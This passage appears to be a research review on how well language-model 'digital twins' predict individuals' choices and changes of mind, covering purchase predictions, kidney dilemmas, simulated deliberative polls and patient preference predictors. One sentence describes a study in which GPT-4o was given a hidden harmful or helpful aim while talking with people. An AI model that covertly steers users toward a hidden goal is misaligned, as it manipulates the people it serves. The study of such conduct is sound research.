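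Those results came from GPT-4.1-mini, so Wang and colleagues also tested six models on predicting how Democrats and Republicans rate each other and how they think the other side rates them, which should suit the models better. From GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4, the average error in predicting group differences fell from 44.8 points to 23.3, but the correlation for individuals rose only from 0.190 to 0.222. Better predictions of group averages are of almost no use to an AI that serves one person.

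### Predicting purchases

Twin-2K-500 also includes the kind of choice a shopping assistant would have to predict. Participants saw 40 products with prices, such as a box of 30 juice pouches for $9.43, and said whether they would buy each one. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) tested predictions for 30 of these people and 20 of the products. When asked again, the participants gave the same answer 85% of the time. GPT-5.4, given each person's full survey history, predicted correctly about 61% of the time.

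Deng and colleagues suspected that the model had plenty of information but used it badly. They had a language model read the purchase questions, suggest traits that might matter, and find the survey answers relevant to each trait. They kept the two traits that improved predictions for a separate group of 20 people, spending restraint and a liking for distinctive brands, which were based on seven survey answers in total. With only this profile and instructions for using it, the small model GPT-5.4 nano predicted correctly about 62% of the time, up from about 57% with the full history. It did at least as well as GPT-5.4 with a tiny fraction of the data, though the difference between their results could easily be chance.

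A decision tree, a simple set of yes-or-no rules fitted to data, was right 68.5% of the time using the same two traits and some facts about the products. Deng and colleagues caution that the comparison is unfair because the tree learned directly from 400 real purchase answers by other people. When they gave the tree the wrong person's traits, it was still right 65.2% of the time. So most of its accuracy came from knowing which products people tend to buy at which prices, and only about three percentage points came from knowing the person.

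A GPT-5.4 twin with a shopper's own survey history did worse than a simple tree with a stranger's history. An AI predicting purchases should therefore start with good data on what people in general buy, then check how much the personal data adds.

### Twenty decisions about kidneys

The most direct way to personalise a prediction is to show the model the person's past choices of the same kind. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used existing data on 132 people who had each made 40 decisions about which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. They put 20 of a person's decisions in the prompt and had a language model predict the other 20. For comparison, they fitted a decision tree and a small neural network to the 20 decisions in the prompt.

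| | Accuracy without the 20 examples | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6% |
| Small neural network | – | 82.4% |

The examples improved the predictions of four of the eight language models and worsened those of the other four. Even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 18 percentage points behind the small neural network. Keswani and colleagues found that people don't always repeat their own answers to such questions, so the network's 82% is probably near the limit. The 20 examples evidently contained enough information to predict these people well, but the language models failed to use it.

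A likely explanation is that the fitted models started with no preference between patients and learned how the person weighed age, drinking and dependants entirely from the 20 decisions. The language models already strongly favoured certain patients. In another part of the study, people chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, while the language models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. A few examples in a prompt may not be enough to overcome those existing preferences. All the language models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may be better at learning from examples.

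The task was also ideally suited to the fitted models because every decision had the same few features. A decision tree cannot take a two-hour interview as input, and it has no data to fit when a person faces an entirely new kind of choice. Even where both methods could be used, the gap was sometimes small. On the General Social Survey, decision trees fitted to other participants' answers reached 72.6%, almost the same accuracy as the prompted twins with interviews and surveys.

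The health-plan user buys insurance once a year, so she has no record of 20 comparable decisions. The AI could instead ask her to make 20 quick choices between invented plans with different prices and hospital bills, and with the risk stated for each. A small model fitted to her answers could then estimate how she trades cost against protection when she knows the odds. She might choose more carelessly between invented plans than real ones, so the AI should leave a few of her answers out of the fitting and check that the model predicts them.

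## Can a language model simulate how a person would change their mind?

The 20 quick choices would not show what the health-plan user would choose after an evening reading the policy documents and a long talk with a friend who once had a large hospital bill. She might notice an objection she had missed, or realise that something she had worried about doesn't matter to her. To estimate that choice, the AI has to predict how she would change her mind.

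Researchers have tried two approaches. One is to collect quick and considered judgments from many people and train a program to predict the considered ones. The other is simulated deliberation, in which a language model plays the person, takes in the information and answers as that person would. The first approach needs examples of considered judgments, which take a lot of time to collect. Simulated deliberation can be done without them, which saves time but also makes it easier to use without any evidence that it works.

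### Learning from quick and considered judgments

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues made an early attempt at the first approach in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018). Their main obstacle was that considered judgments take a long time to collect. If someone needs five hours to check the facts in a lecture, that work produces only one judgment. The research organisation Ought describes the proposed solution on its page about the project, *Predicting Slow Judgments*. The researchers would collect many quick judgments and only a few considered ones, and the program would use the quick judgments as rough hints about what people would say after more work.

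The project had three tasks:

- Estimation: is the weight of a blue whale less than 50,000 kg? People could not look anything up. They answered within 15 seconds, then had another 60 seconds and another 180 seconds to revise.
- Political statements: is a politician's claim true? People could search the web, and the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.
- Research papers: how useful is this machine-learning paper for your own research?

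The third task most resembles an informed choice, because the answer depends on what the person wants, but too few volunteers took part in it. For the other two tasks, more than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgments of how likely a claim was to be true. The programs had to predict what probability a particular person would assign to a claim after the full time. The table shows the programs' average squared error, where lower is better.

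| | Estimation | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best program, trained on all the considered judgments | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best program, trained on 3% of them | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Predict that everyone is certain of the right answer | 0.216 | 0.242 |

The best program reduced the error by 29% on the estimation questions but only 10% on the political statements. When Evans and colleagues hid nearly all the considered judgments during training, the programs kept about two-thirds of this improvement. This is promising for a company that has recorded millions of quick choices and could pay a few hundred users to think carefully.

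In the last row, predicting that everyone would reach the right answer was much worse than always predicting 50%, because people were often still unsure or mistaken after several minutes. An AI would make a similar error if it assumed that the informed user would choose the plan the AI considers best.

Evans and colleagues concluded that their data were probably not good enough for testing such programs. People's considered judgments were too similar to their quick ones, so there was little change to predict. Half of the participants answered five questions or fewer, which made it hard to distinguish lasting differences between people from noise. One of the two best programs ignored who was answering and relied on other people's judgments of the same question. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for a program to learn from the wording which questions people find hard. Current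 language models could help with this last problem, but an AI would still need many examples of a particular user changing her mind to learn how she does it.

Researchers have since used language models to predict how people's beliefs change. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (*The Hidden Puppet Master*, 2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK discuss a practical question with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful or helpful. People rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Language models' predictions of the change correlated at about 0.3 to 0.5 with the real change, which makes the typical error 5% to 13% smaller than it would be if the average change were predicted for everyone. Some models consistently predicted too much change and others too little.

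This is better than most digital twins did on people's present choices. But part of this result may come from recognising which way the chatbot was pushing, which an AI could do without knowing anything about the person.

### Asking a model to play the person

Simulated deliberation usually has four steps:

1. The model receives data about a person and answers a question as that person.
2. It receives the same data again, together with the information package. Some versions add a discussion with other simulated people.
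3. It answers the question again.
4. Researchers compare the change in its answers with the change in real people's answers.

Comparing changes is useful because a twin's initial answer can differ from the user's and still change by the right amount. Suppose the health-plan user would pay at most 900 extra for plan B, while her twin would pay 800. After reading that the risk is 20%, the twin would pay 400. The AI can subtract the twin's drop of 400 from the user's 900, which gives 500. Plan B costs 600 extra, so the AI predicts that she would switch to plan A.

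But the twin's answer might have dropped after reading any text. Suppose its answer is 650 after an article about gardening. Then only the drop from 650 to 400 is due to the facts about insurance. The user's estimated limit becomes 900 − 250 = 650, and the AI predicts that she would keep plan B. A simulation therefore needs a control in which the twin reads irrelevant text.

A twin may also show how the language model reacts rather than how the person would. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's own stated beliefs shifted in up to 72.7% of cases when someone tried to persuade it with relevant facts. If the model is that easy to persuade, a stubborn person it simulates may also be easy to persuade.

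### Four days in Texas, simulated

The organisers of the four-day deliberative poll America in One Room surveyed the same voters before and after it, so researchers can check simulated changes of mind against real ones. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) built personas of 526 participants from 13 facts about each, including party, age, income and state. The personas answered survey questions with and without balanced briefing materials in the prompt.

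The clearest errors were on five statements about supporters of the other party, such as "they just don't know enough". Participants rated each statement from 0 to 10. A negative number in the table means hostility fell.

| | Average change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

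After reading balanced information, people became less hostile, but GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile. DeepSeek's personas barely changed. The other three models' personas became less hostile, but their shift was five to seven times as large as people's.

Those multiples are too high because one of the five statements is favourable to the other party. The statement is that the other party has good reasons for its views, though the respondent's own side has better ones. People's agreement with it rose by 1.01 points, which was counted in the average as a rise in hostility when it is a fall. With this statement reverse-scored, people's hostility fell by 0.62 and Gemini's by 1.31, about twice as far. The multiples for Claude and Llama would probably shrink too. GPT-5.1 is still wrong, because its hostility rises by 0.53.

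Wali and Tayyab also ran a control in which personas read irrelevant encyclopedia articles, on subjects such as the history of pasta. Average hostility fell by 0.75 for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, so more than half of Gemini's original change may have had nothing to do with the briefing. GPT-5.1's result looks worse against this control, because hostility was 1.25 higher after the political briefing than after the articles.

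Wording also mattered a great deal. The original statements referred to "those people", so the models had to work out which party this meant. When the researchers named the other party, Gemini's change shrank to −0.34 and GPT-5.1's to +0.24. Gemini's large error may have come more from an ambiguous question than from a false idea of how voters change their minds.

GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions, moving in the wrong direction on 12 of 47, compared with four of the five questions about the other party. Its average change on policy differed from people's by only 0.04 points. A health plan has little to do with party loyalty, so the policy result is more relevant here. But real participants' answers to policy questions changed by about 2 points each, and many of those changes cancelled out in the average. Only 33% of their answers moved by less than one point, compared with 59% of GPT-5.1's.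 A simulation can therefore match the average change while badly underestimating how much individuals change their minds.

The comparison was also uneven, because people had four days of discussion while the personas only read a briefing. The models had to reply with a single number, and the main tests did not let them reason first. Letting Gemini reason step by step corrected the direction of its errors but not their size. A simulated group discussion reduced GPT-5.1's errors but made Gemini's worse, so neither change reliably fixed the errors.

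### A discussion that made little difference

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) recreated the poll with 498 simulated citizens based on records from its first survey. The personas gave each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated citizens read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then discussed the question in groups of six for three rounds.

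The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side. The last column comes from a control described below.

| | At the start | After information | After discussion | After thinking alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
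| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The real panel always had a majority for resuming construction, but all six models ended with a majority against it. In five of the six, the summaries in the information stage lowered support for the reactors, while the real panel's support rose slightly after it studied the arguments.

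When the researchers asked them directly, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming, but having this information evidently didn't help them simulate the poll.

As a control, Jang and colleagues had the same simulated citizens speak for three rounds without seeing what anyone else said. The final percentages were within nine points of those reached with discussion. On eight other policy questions, five of the six models also produced nearly the same average results with or without discussion. Discussion did change the results for some individual groups, but most of the apparent persuasion happened without it.

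A group's starting opinions often made little difference either. On six of seven policy questions, GPT-6-sol's groups ended up close together whether they had begun unanimously on one side, unanimously on the other, or evenly split. This suggests that the model tends to drift towards its own conclusion. A reader would not notice this from the transcripts, because the speakers responded to one another and gave reasons. Other language models rated speeches from the control at least as highly for reasoning and respect, so a convincing transcript is poor evidence that the discussion changed anything.

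One line in the prompt had a much larger effect than the discussion. Without a reminder of which side they had started on, 40% to 50% of the simulated citizens switched. When a line stated the side they had taken in the first round, 0% to 27% did, depending on the model. An AI simulating the health-plan user could therefore predict that she would switch to plan A if its prompt left out the words "you support plan B", and that she would stick with plan B if the prompt included them. Including them seems more realistic because the real user knows what she bought, but a model may treat the line as an instruction to defend that plan.

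Source labels had a similar effect. Jang and colleagues showed simulated citizens an argument against their current position and varied only who had supposedly made it. With GPT-6-sol, 93% switched sides when the argument appeared as their own last remark, 75% when it had no source, 34% when it came from an expert and 18% when it came from another participant. People also trust some sources more than others, but an AI whose answers change this much with the label should vary the label and report the range.

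This comparison has much the same limits as the American one. Five facts describe a person only roughly, and two short summaries and three rounds of remarks are a poor substitute for weeks of study materials and a three-day meeting. The models ran with their reasoning mode off. The poll's organisers also did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so the researchers could compare only group percentages.

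### Would richer personal data help?

A twin built from a two-hour interview might do much better, since interviews improved predictions of people's present opinions, but neither of the two deliberation tests used such twins. There is a little evidence from experiments that vary the wording or information people receive. According to Wang and colleagues, the twins in Twin-2K-500, which had hundreds of each person's survey answers, reproduced about half of the effects tested. So even with rich data, a twin may fail to react as people do, although these experiments were short and did not ask people to reconsider a decision.

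*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) compared each twin's change of mind with that of the person it was based on. It used an experiment in which 341 people rated a political statement, saw other participants' ratings and could then revise their own. Each twin had its person's demographic details and personality test results, and saw the same ratings. With all 12 models tested, the twins' changes were at best weakly correlated with their human counterparts' changes.

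The twins also conformed too much. The researchers measured the correlation between people's changes in rating and the gap between their own rating and the average rating they saw. The correlation was about 0.32 for people, higher for 11 of the 12 models, and 0.47 on average for the six models that answered without step-by-step reasoning. If an AI tells a twin that most informed users choose plan A, the twin may switch to plan A just because most users chose it.

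The study is a limited guide to informed choice because it used open models, some of them very small, and the new information was other people's opinions. A stronger model with more information about the person might respond better to facts. None of these studies built twins from long interviews, gave each twin and its human counterpart the same information, and compared how their answers changed.

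### Playing the person or predicting from outside

An AI can tell a language model "you are this user" or ask it what this user would do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared these two approaches using ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark replies that change it. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight language models judged each reply separately, first as the poster and then as an outside observer.

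When they played the author, the models were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.5, the newest model, did best. Chance-corrected agreement with the real authors was between 0.08 and 0.18 (Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made different mistakes depending on the point of view it took, though its overall accuracy hardly changed. When it answered as the author, 38% of its judgments wrongly predicted that a reply would succeed, and 8% wrongly predicted that one would fail. When it answered as an observer, the figures were 9% and 38%. All eight models predicted success less often as observers. An AI could therefore run the simulation from both points of view and treat a prediction as unreliable if the answers differ.

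Chen and colleagues also found that people were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in material their post had not covered, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the post. This difference is worrying for estimates of informed choice, because the fact most likely to change the health-plan user's mind may be one she has never considered, and the simulation may underestimate its effect.

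The low scores may exaggerate the models' weakness, however, because the task was hard. The models had no information about each author beyond a single post. Some replies might also have persuaded the author only after further discussion, and these would be recorded as failures. Nobody knows how well a friend of the author would have done.

### Training a representative

Training models on what people actually said improves the results. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) recorded 2,788 Americans discussing controversial topics in groups of four. Each person privately rated a statement before and after having a short chat with each of the other three. The models simulating them were given each person's demographic details, initial rating and reasons, and first public message. Without further training, the simulated opinions converged much more than people's did.

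The researchers then trained three small models on some of the conversations and tested them on groups left out of the training. The simulated groups' convergence became much closer to that of the real groups, and training also helped on topics the models had not seen. But errors remained in how the simulated participants changed their opinions, which is what matters when predicting how one user would change their mind.

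*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports more favourable results. People in the UK were put in small groups, and each person wrote an opinion on a political question. An AI mediator drafted a statement that the group might agree on, everyone wrote a critique of the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models to write the critique on a person's behalf, using the question, the person's opinion and the draft. The dataset covered 2,290 people, and the researchers tested the models on 462 whom they had left out of training.

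A representative does not need to use the person's exact words. It can do its job if its critique leads to a final statement that suits the person equally well. Let g(ω) be how much the person would agree with a final statement ω. The researchers measured the gap between

g(ω from the person's critique) and g(ω from the representative's critique).

This gap was small or absent with trained representatives, even when they replaced everyone in the group. Untrained models did significantly worse. In one example, a participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people away. The larger trained model's output made the same point, while the untrained version's output expressed doubt that there should be a tax at all.

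This is the best evidence here that a model can respond to new text on behalf of a particular person. It is weaker evidence about changes of mind, because the model had already read the person's opinion and could often just apply it to the draft. Another language model estimated g, so the participants never said whether their representatives had spoken for them. The mediator also tended to ignore unusual critiques, so replacing one person could easily leave the result unchanged. Jarrett and colleagues present the representatives as a tool for simulation rather than a substitute for human decision-makers, and recommend checking them with real people.

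For the health-plan user, the equivalent would be to inform several thousand other users, record what they chose and why, and train a model on their answers. The AI could then test the model on users whose answers were not in the training data. This method still needs considered judgments, which simulated deliberation was supposed to make unnecessary, but it needs them only from other users.

### Finding things for the user to consider

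A simulation that predicts badly may still produce useful arguments. In GPT-6-sol's discussions, the simulated citizens gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and 4.1 by the end. About three-quarters gave reasons for both sides. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated deliberation to bring out arguments and points of view for people to examine.

An AI could do this for the health-plan user as follows:

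1. It runs several simulations, some starting from plan A and others from plan B.
2. It collects the distinct reasons and removes repetitions.
3. It checks any factual claims.
4. It shows the user a few points on each side that she has not mentioned, and asks whether any of them matter to her.

A simulated user might point out, for example, that someone on plan A could set aside the 600 she saves each year and cover a 2,000 bill after three years and four months. Another might reply that she could go to hospital in the first year, or might spend the money on something else. The real user may know at once whether she would keep such a fund. The AI can use her answer as evidence of her preferences without trusting the simulation's choice of plan.

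This approach is much less risky because a bad suggestion usually wastes only a little of the user's time. The AI can still steer her by choosing which reasons she sees, so the earlier safeguards apply. The number of simulated people who give a reason should not count as evidence that it is important, because they all come from the same model and may repeat an argument that the model tends to produce.

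It is also unclear how many relevant considerations a simulation would find. Jang and colleagues could compare their simulated citizens with real opinions, but had no record of the arguments real people found important. Chuang and colleagues' data could help, because participants explained their opinions in writing before and after the discussion. Researchers could check how many of the reasons people added afterwards also appear in a simulation's list. A simulation that misses most of them would leave the user wrongly believing she had thought of everything.

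## How well can a patient's choice be predicted when the patient cannot decide?

Suppose the health-plan user arrives at hospital unconscious, and someone has to decide whether she should have a risky operation. Doctors will usually ask a surrogate, usually a relative, to decide for her. In many countries the surrogate should choose what the patient would choose if she were able to, a standard called substituted judgment. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) call the question of what the patient would choose the "counterfactual question" in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*. It is close to the question an AI faces when it estimates an informed choice. Relatives have been answering the counterfactual question for decades, so researchers have been able to measure how well people answer it.

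Accurate prediction matters most when no treatment is clearly best. For example, whether a patient should have an operation may depend on how she weighs a longer life against the risk of severe disability. She could have recorded her wishes in an advance directive, but most people never write one, and those who do often don't foresee the situation they end up in.

An estimate of a patient's choice can also be hard to confirm. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, point out that the patient may die without regaining the ability to decide. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her, so her answer may differ from the one she would have given before.

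### How often relatives are right

Researchers can't ask unconscious patients what they would choose, so they ask people who can still decide. They describe a situation, such as being in a coma after a stroke with little chance of waking, and ask whether the person would want doctors to restart her heart if it stopped. Separately, they ask her surrogate to predict her answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies of this kind, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 situations. Surrogates predicted correctly 68% of the time.

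Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and talking about treatment beforehand didn't help either. But the evidence on talking is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review in which the median accuracy was 71%, includes a 1994 study that linked earlier conversations to more accurate predictions and a 1997 study in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss her values with a researcher. According to *I Wish I Knew*, which covers older couples, conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know, so a surrogate's confidence may be a poor guide to her accuracy.

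Even 68% can overstate how well surrogates know patients' wishes, because a surrogate can be right without knowing anything about the patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* reports predictions by 200 surrogates about treatment with tPA, a drug that dissolves clots. The last column of the table shows how often someone would be right by always predicting the most common answer.

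| Choice | Surrogates right | Most common answer right |
|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Clot-removal procedure or tPA | 87% | 90.5% |
| Standard randomised trial or tPA | 74% | 78.5% |

Relatives did slightly worse than a rule that treats everyone alike. Cohen's κ corrects for this kind of easy success:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

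In the first row, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates said yes to tPA. Randomly paired patients and surrogates would agree 95.1% of the time, so the observed 96% agreement gives a κ of only 0.18. For a fourth choice, whether to join a trial with a more flexible design, κ was −0.02, no better than chance.

The patients' inconsistency may explain some of the surrogates' errors, but it doesn't explain why a simple rule did better than the surrogates, because inconsistency affects the rule's accuracy too.

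### Predicting from what similar people want

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tested a rule based on surveys of the American public. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and refuses it otherwise. Many of the situations were described without exact chances, so the researchers relied on whether the description of the outlook was hopeful.

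The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases, even though the rule uses no information about the patient except her medical condition. Surrogates scored higher here than in the full review, probably because the situations the rule could handle were easier.

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version, the Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey a large sample of the population about many medical situations and record each person's age, sex and other characteristics. When a patient can't decide, a computer would use the answers of people like her to estimate what she wants. This method also relies on other people's choices, but the people surveyed need not be well informed.

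In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) built the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning. With data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing, they predicted whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used facts that a hospital would probably have on record, and a third added more about the person's preferences. All three predicted the participants' choices more accurately than their own partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

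That accuracy is less impressive when compared with always predicting the most common answer. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) used data from the same Swiss survey programme and found that 65.2% of people aged 58 and over wanted resuscitation. If the proportion was similar in the predictor's sample, always predicting "yes" would have been right about 65% of the time, only about five percentage points less than the best model.

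### Predicting from the patient's own records

A prediction based on similar people will be wrong for a patient with unusual wishes. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Her emails suggest that she would accept it, even though most young women like her might refuse it.

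The proposed predictor, known as the P4, is a language model that developers train further on material by or about one patient. This could include emails, social-media posts, health records, transcripts of conversations with doctors, and answers to questionnaires. Developers could repeat the medically relevant material more often in training to give it more influence. The P4 would also estimate how sure the patient is of her preference and how she would want others to decide for her, such as how much say her family should have.

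Earp and colleagues had not finished and tested a detailed prototype of the P4 when they replied to their critics in April 2026. Their case for its accuracy relies partly on the digital twins built from two-hour interviews. They write that a P4 that scored something like the twins' 85% would be much better than most surrogates. But that 85% is measured against how consistently people repeat their own answers, while the surrogates' 68% is plain accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show whether a P4 would predict better than a surrogate.

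### Learning from answers to medical dilemmas

Another approach is for an AI to give the patient a series of hypothetical medical choices while she can still decide, and to learn from her answers how she makes trade-offs.

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a discrete choice experiment, in which patients repeatedly chose between options that differed in expected survival, the chance of living a long time, limits on health, and cost to the patient. GPT-4 predicted each patient's answers to 20 questions from their answers to the other 28. It was right 70.5% of the time, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

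In a separate test, GPT-4's accuracy was 53% after five example answers, barely better than chance. It rose to 64% after ten and then levelled off. A patient would probably be willing to answer ten questions. However, GPT-4 did better when the two treatments differed more obviously, whereas a surrogate needs help when the options are nearly as good as each other.

Cheng and colleagues generated the 50 simulated patients from the answers of people who had had cancer. In a follow-up, they describe the preferences in this earlier kind of data as homogeneous. The 70.5% therefore shows that GPT-4 can work out what a typical patient values, but is weak evidence that it can find how one patient's values differ.

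The follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), gave the artificial patients more varied preferences. Each of 605 patients made six choices between donor kidneys that differed in waiting time and in how long they would work well. GPT-4 predicted one choice from some of the others:

| Earlier choices GPT-4 saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% |
| 5 | 80.0% |

One choice reveals little about a person, so most of GPT-4's 75.5% accuracy probably comes from knowing what people in general want from a kidney. Four more choices raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. GPT-4's average stated confidence was close to its accuracy. This is encouraging, but the averages could match even if GPT-4 were no more confident in its correct predictions than in its wrong ones.

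Results from real people are less favourable to language models. In the kidney decisions that Dickerson and colleagues studied, a small neural network did much better than the language models, and it was still right 76% of the time when people were allowed to be undecided. GPT-4 and the models in that study are several generations old, but a developer who has a patient's answers to structured dilemmas should try a simple fitted model first.

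Thiha and colleagues (August 2026) studied 12 pairs of patients and their surrogates, comparing each surrogate with an agent trained on the patient's answers to dilemmas. The agent correctly predicted the patient's choice 81.7% of the time, compared with 55.0% for surrogates alone and 61.7% for surrogates with the agent's help.

These percentages would be consistent with five predictions per pair, or 60 in total, of which the agent got 49 right, the surrogates alone 33, and the surrogates with help 37. Five answers from one patient are not independent, because a patient with unusual values can be hard to predict every time. If all 60 predictions were independent, the margins of error would be about 10 points for the agent and 13 for the surrogates alone, and chance would be unlikely to explain the agent's lead. In the worst case, each pair counts as only one observation, so the margins grow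 to about 22 and 28 points and chance could explain the lead.

The agent probably predicted these patients' choices better than their surrogates did, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. The surrogates' 55% accuracy is well below the usual 68%, so the gap might be smaller with other patient-surrogate pairs or other dilemmas. With the agent's help, the surrogates made only four more correct predictions out of 60, which is consistent with no benefit. If they could see the agent's predictions, they must have rejected many correct ones, because copying the agent every time would have given them its 81.7% accuracy.

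An accurate agent also needs limits on its authority. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in which 15 people trained a prototype agent to speak for them in decisions about their future care. It concludes that developers must keep users' expectations realistic and settle who is accountable for the agent and when it should stop acting. The patient could set some of these limits herself, for instance by allowing the agent to advise on resuscitation but not to overrule her daughter.

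### Is a personalised predictor unnecessary or unhelpful?

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a predictor trained on a patient's digital records fails whatever those records contain.

If the patient's records include relevant evidence, such as a message to a friend about never wanting to live on a ventilator, the family and doctors can read it themselves and don't need a model to imitate the patient. Reading it is also better, because training discards the date, the recipient and whether the patient was joking. If the records contain nothing relevant, the model will still produce an answer in the patient's style, but the content will come from patterns in the general population, which a personalised predictor was supposed to avoid. The family can't tell from the answer whether it reflects the patient's records or those general patterns, so they may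 mistake a generic guess for the patient's own view.

Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search the patient's records for relevant statements, quote them with their dates and sources, and sort them into those for and against the treatment. The family and doctors would interpret them together.

This argument is strong for emails and social-media posts. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 that explains its prediction by citing a 1990 email in which a man named John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. The useful part is the email, which the retriever would find without adding a prediction. A language model's explanation may also not be the real basis for its answer.

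The argument is weaker when the evidence consists of many small clues. Suppose a patient never mentioned dialysis but answered 20 dilemmas, and in nearly all of them accepted unpleasant treatment as long as she would still recognise her family. The retriever would have no statement about dialysis to show. Her relatives could read all 20 answers, but combining them takes a calculation that a small fitted model can do well, as the kidney decisions showed. The prediction would still be based on her own values. Marchegiani's dilemma depends on the assumption that the records either contain the answer or don't, but they often contain partial evidence of what someone wants.

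The retriever also leaves relatives to infer the patient's choice, which is the hardest step and one they get wrong about a third of the time. Better evidence should help them, but they might give too much weight to one vivid remark. The search could also miss the statement that matters. To test this fairly, researchers could give some surrogates the retrieved statements and others a prediction, then compare how often each group's answers match the patient's.

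### Does a prediction respect the patient's autonomy?

Some critics object to prediction even if it is accurate. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues reviewed 16 publications in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) and found more arguments against AI predictors than for them. Many concern autonomy, a person's right to run her life according to her own reasons.

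One objection applies mainly to predictors based on surveys. On a strict view, a decision for S should rest only on reasons she would have accepted. Her insurance status may help predict whether she would refuse tube feeding, but she is unlikely to have given it as her reason. The P4 was meant to answer this objection by using her own words and past decisions.

The ethicists Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who both worked on the Swiss predictor, think this isn't enough. In their view, respecting a patient means understanding and applying her reasons, and a language model can't do that. Earp and colleagues reply that a predictor has a narrower purpose. If a patient would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, they argue, his family is better off knowing this even if nobody can say exactly why. They want families and doctors to treat the prediction as one piece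 of evidence and to remain responsible for the decision.

This reply doesn't show that following a prediction is the same as following a patient's decision, since S never made a decision about tube feeding and no method can supply one. But her husband's guess isn't her decision either, and if it is less accurate than the prediction, it is hard to see why relying on it alone would respect her more. The objection is therefore a reason not to treat a prediction as the patient's consent, but it isn't a reason to withhold the prediction from the people who have to decide.

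A patient can also say in advance whether she wants a predictor used. In a survey that Refolo and colleagues describe, 78.9% of 1,169 people said they would want one used if a car accident left them unable to decide, while 15.2% were opposed. Using a predictor for a patient who asked for one follows her own decision, but if she was opposed, using even a perfectly accurate one would go against her wishes about how others should decide for her.

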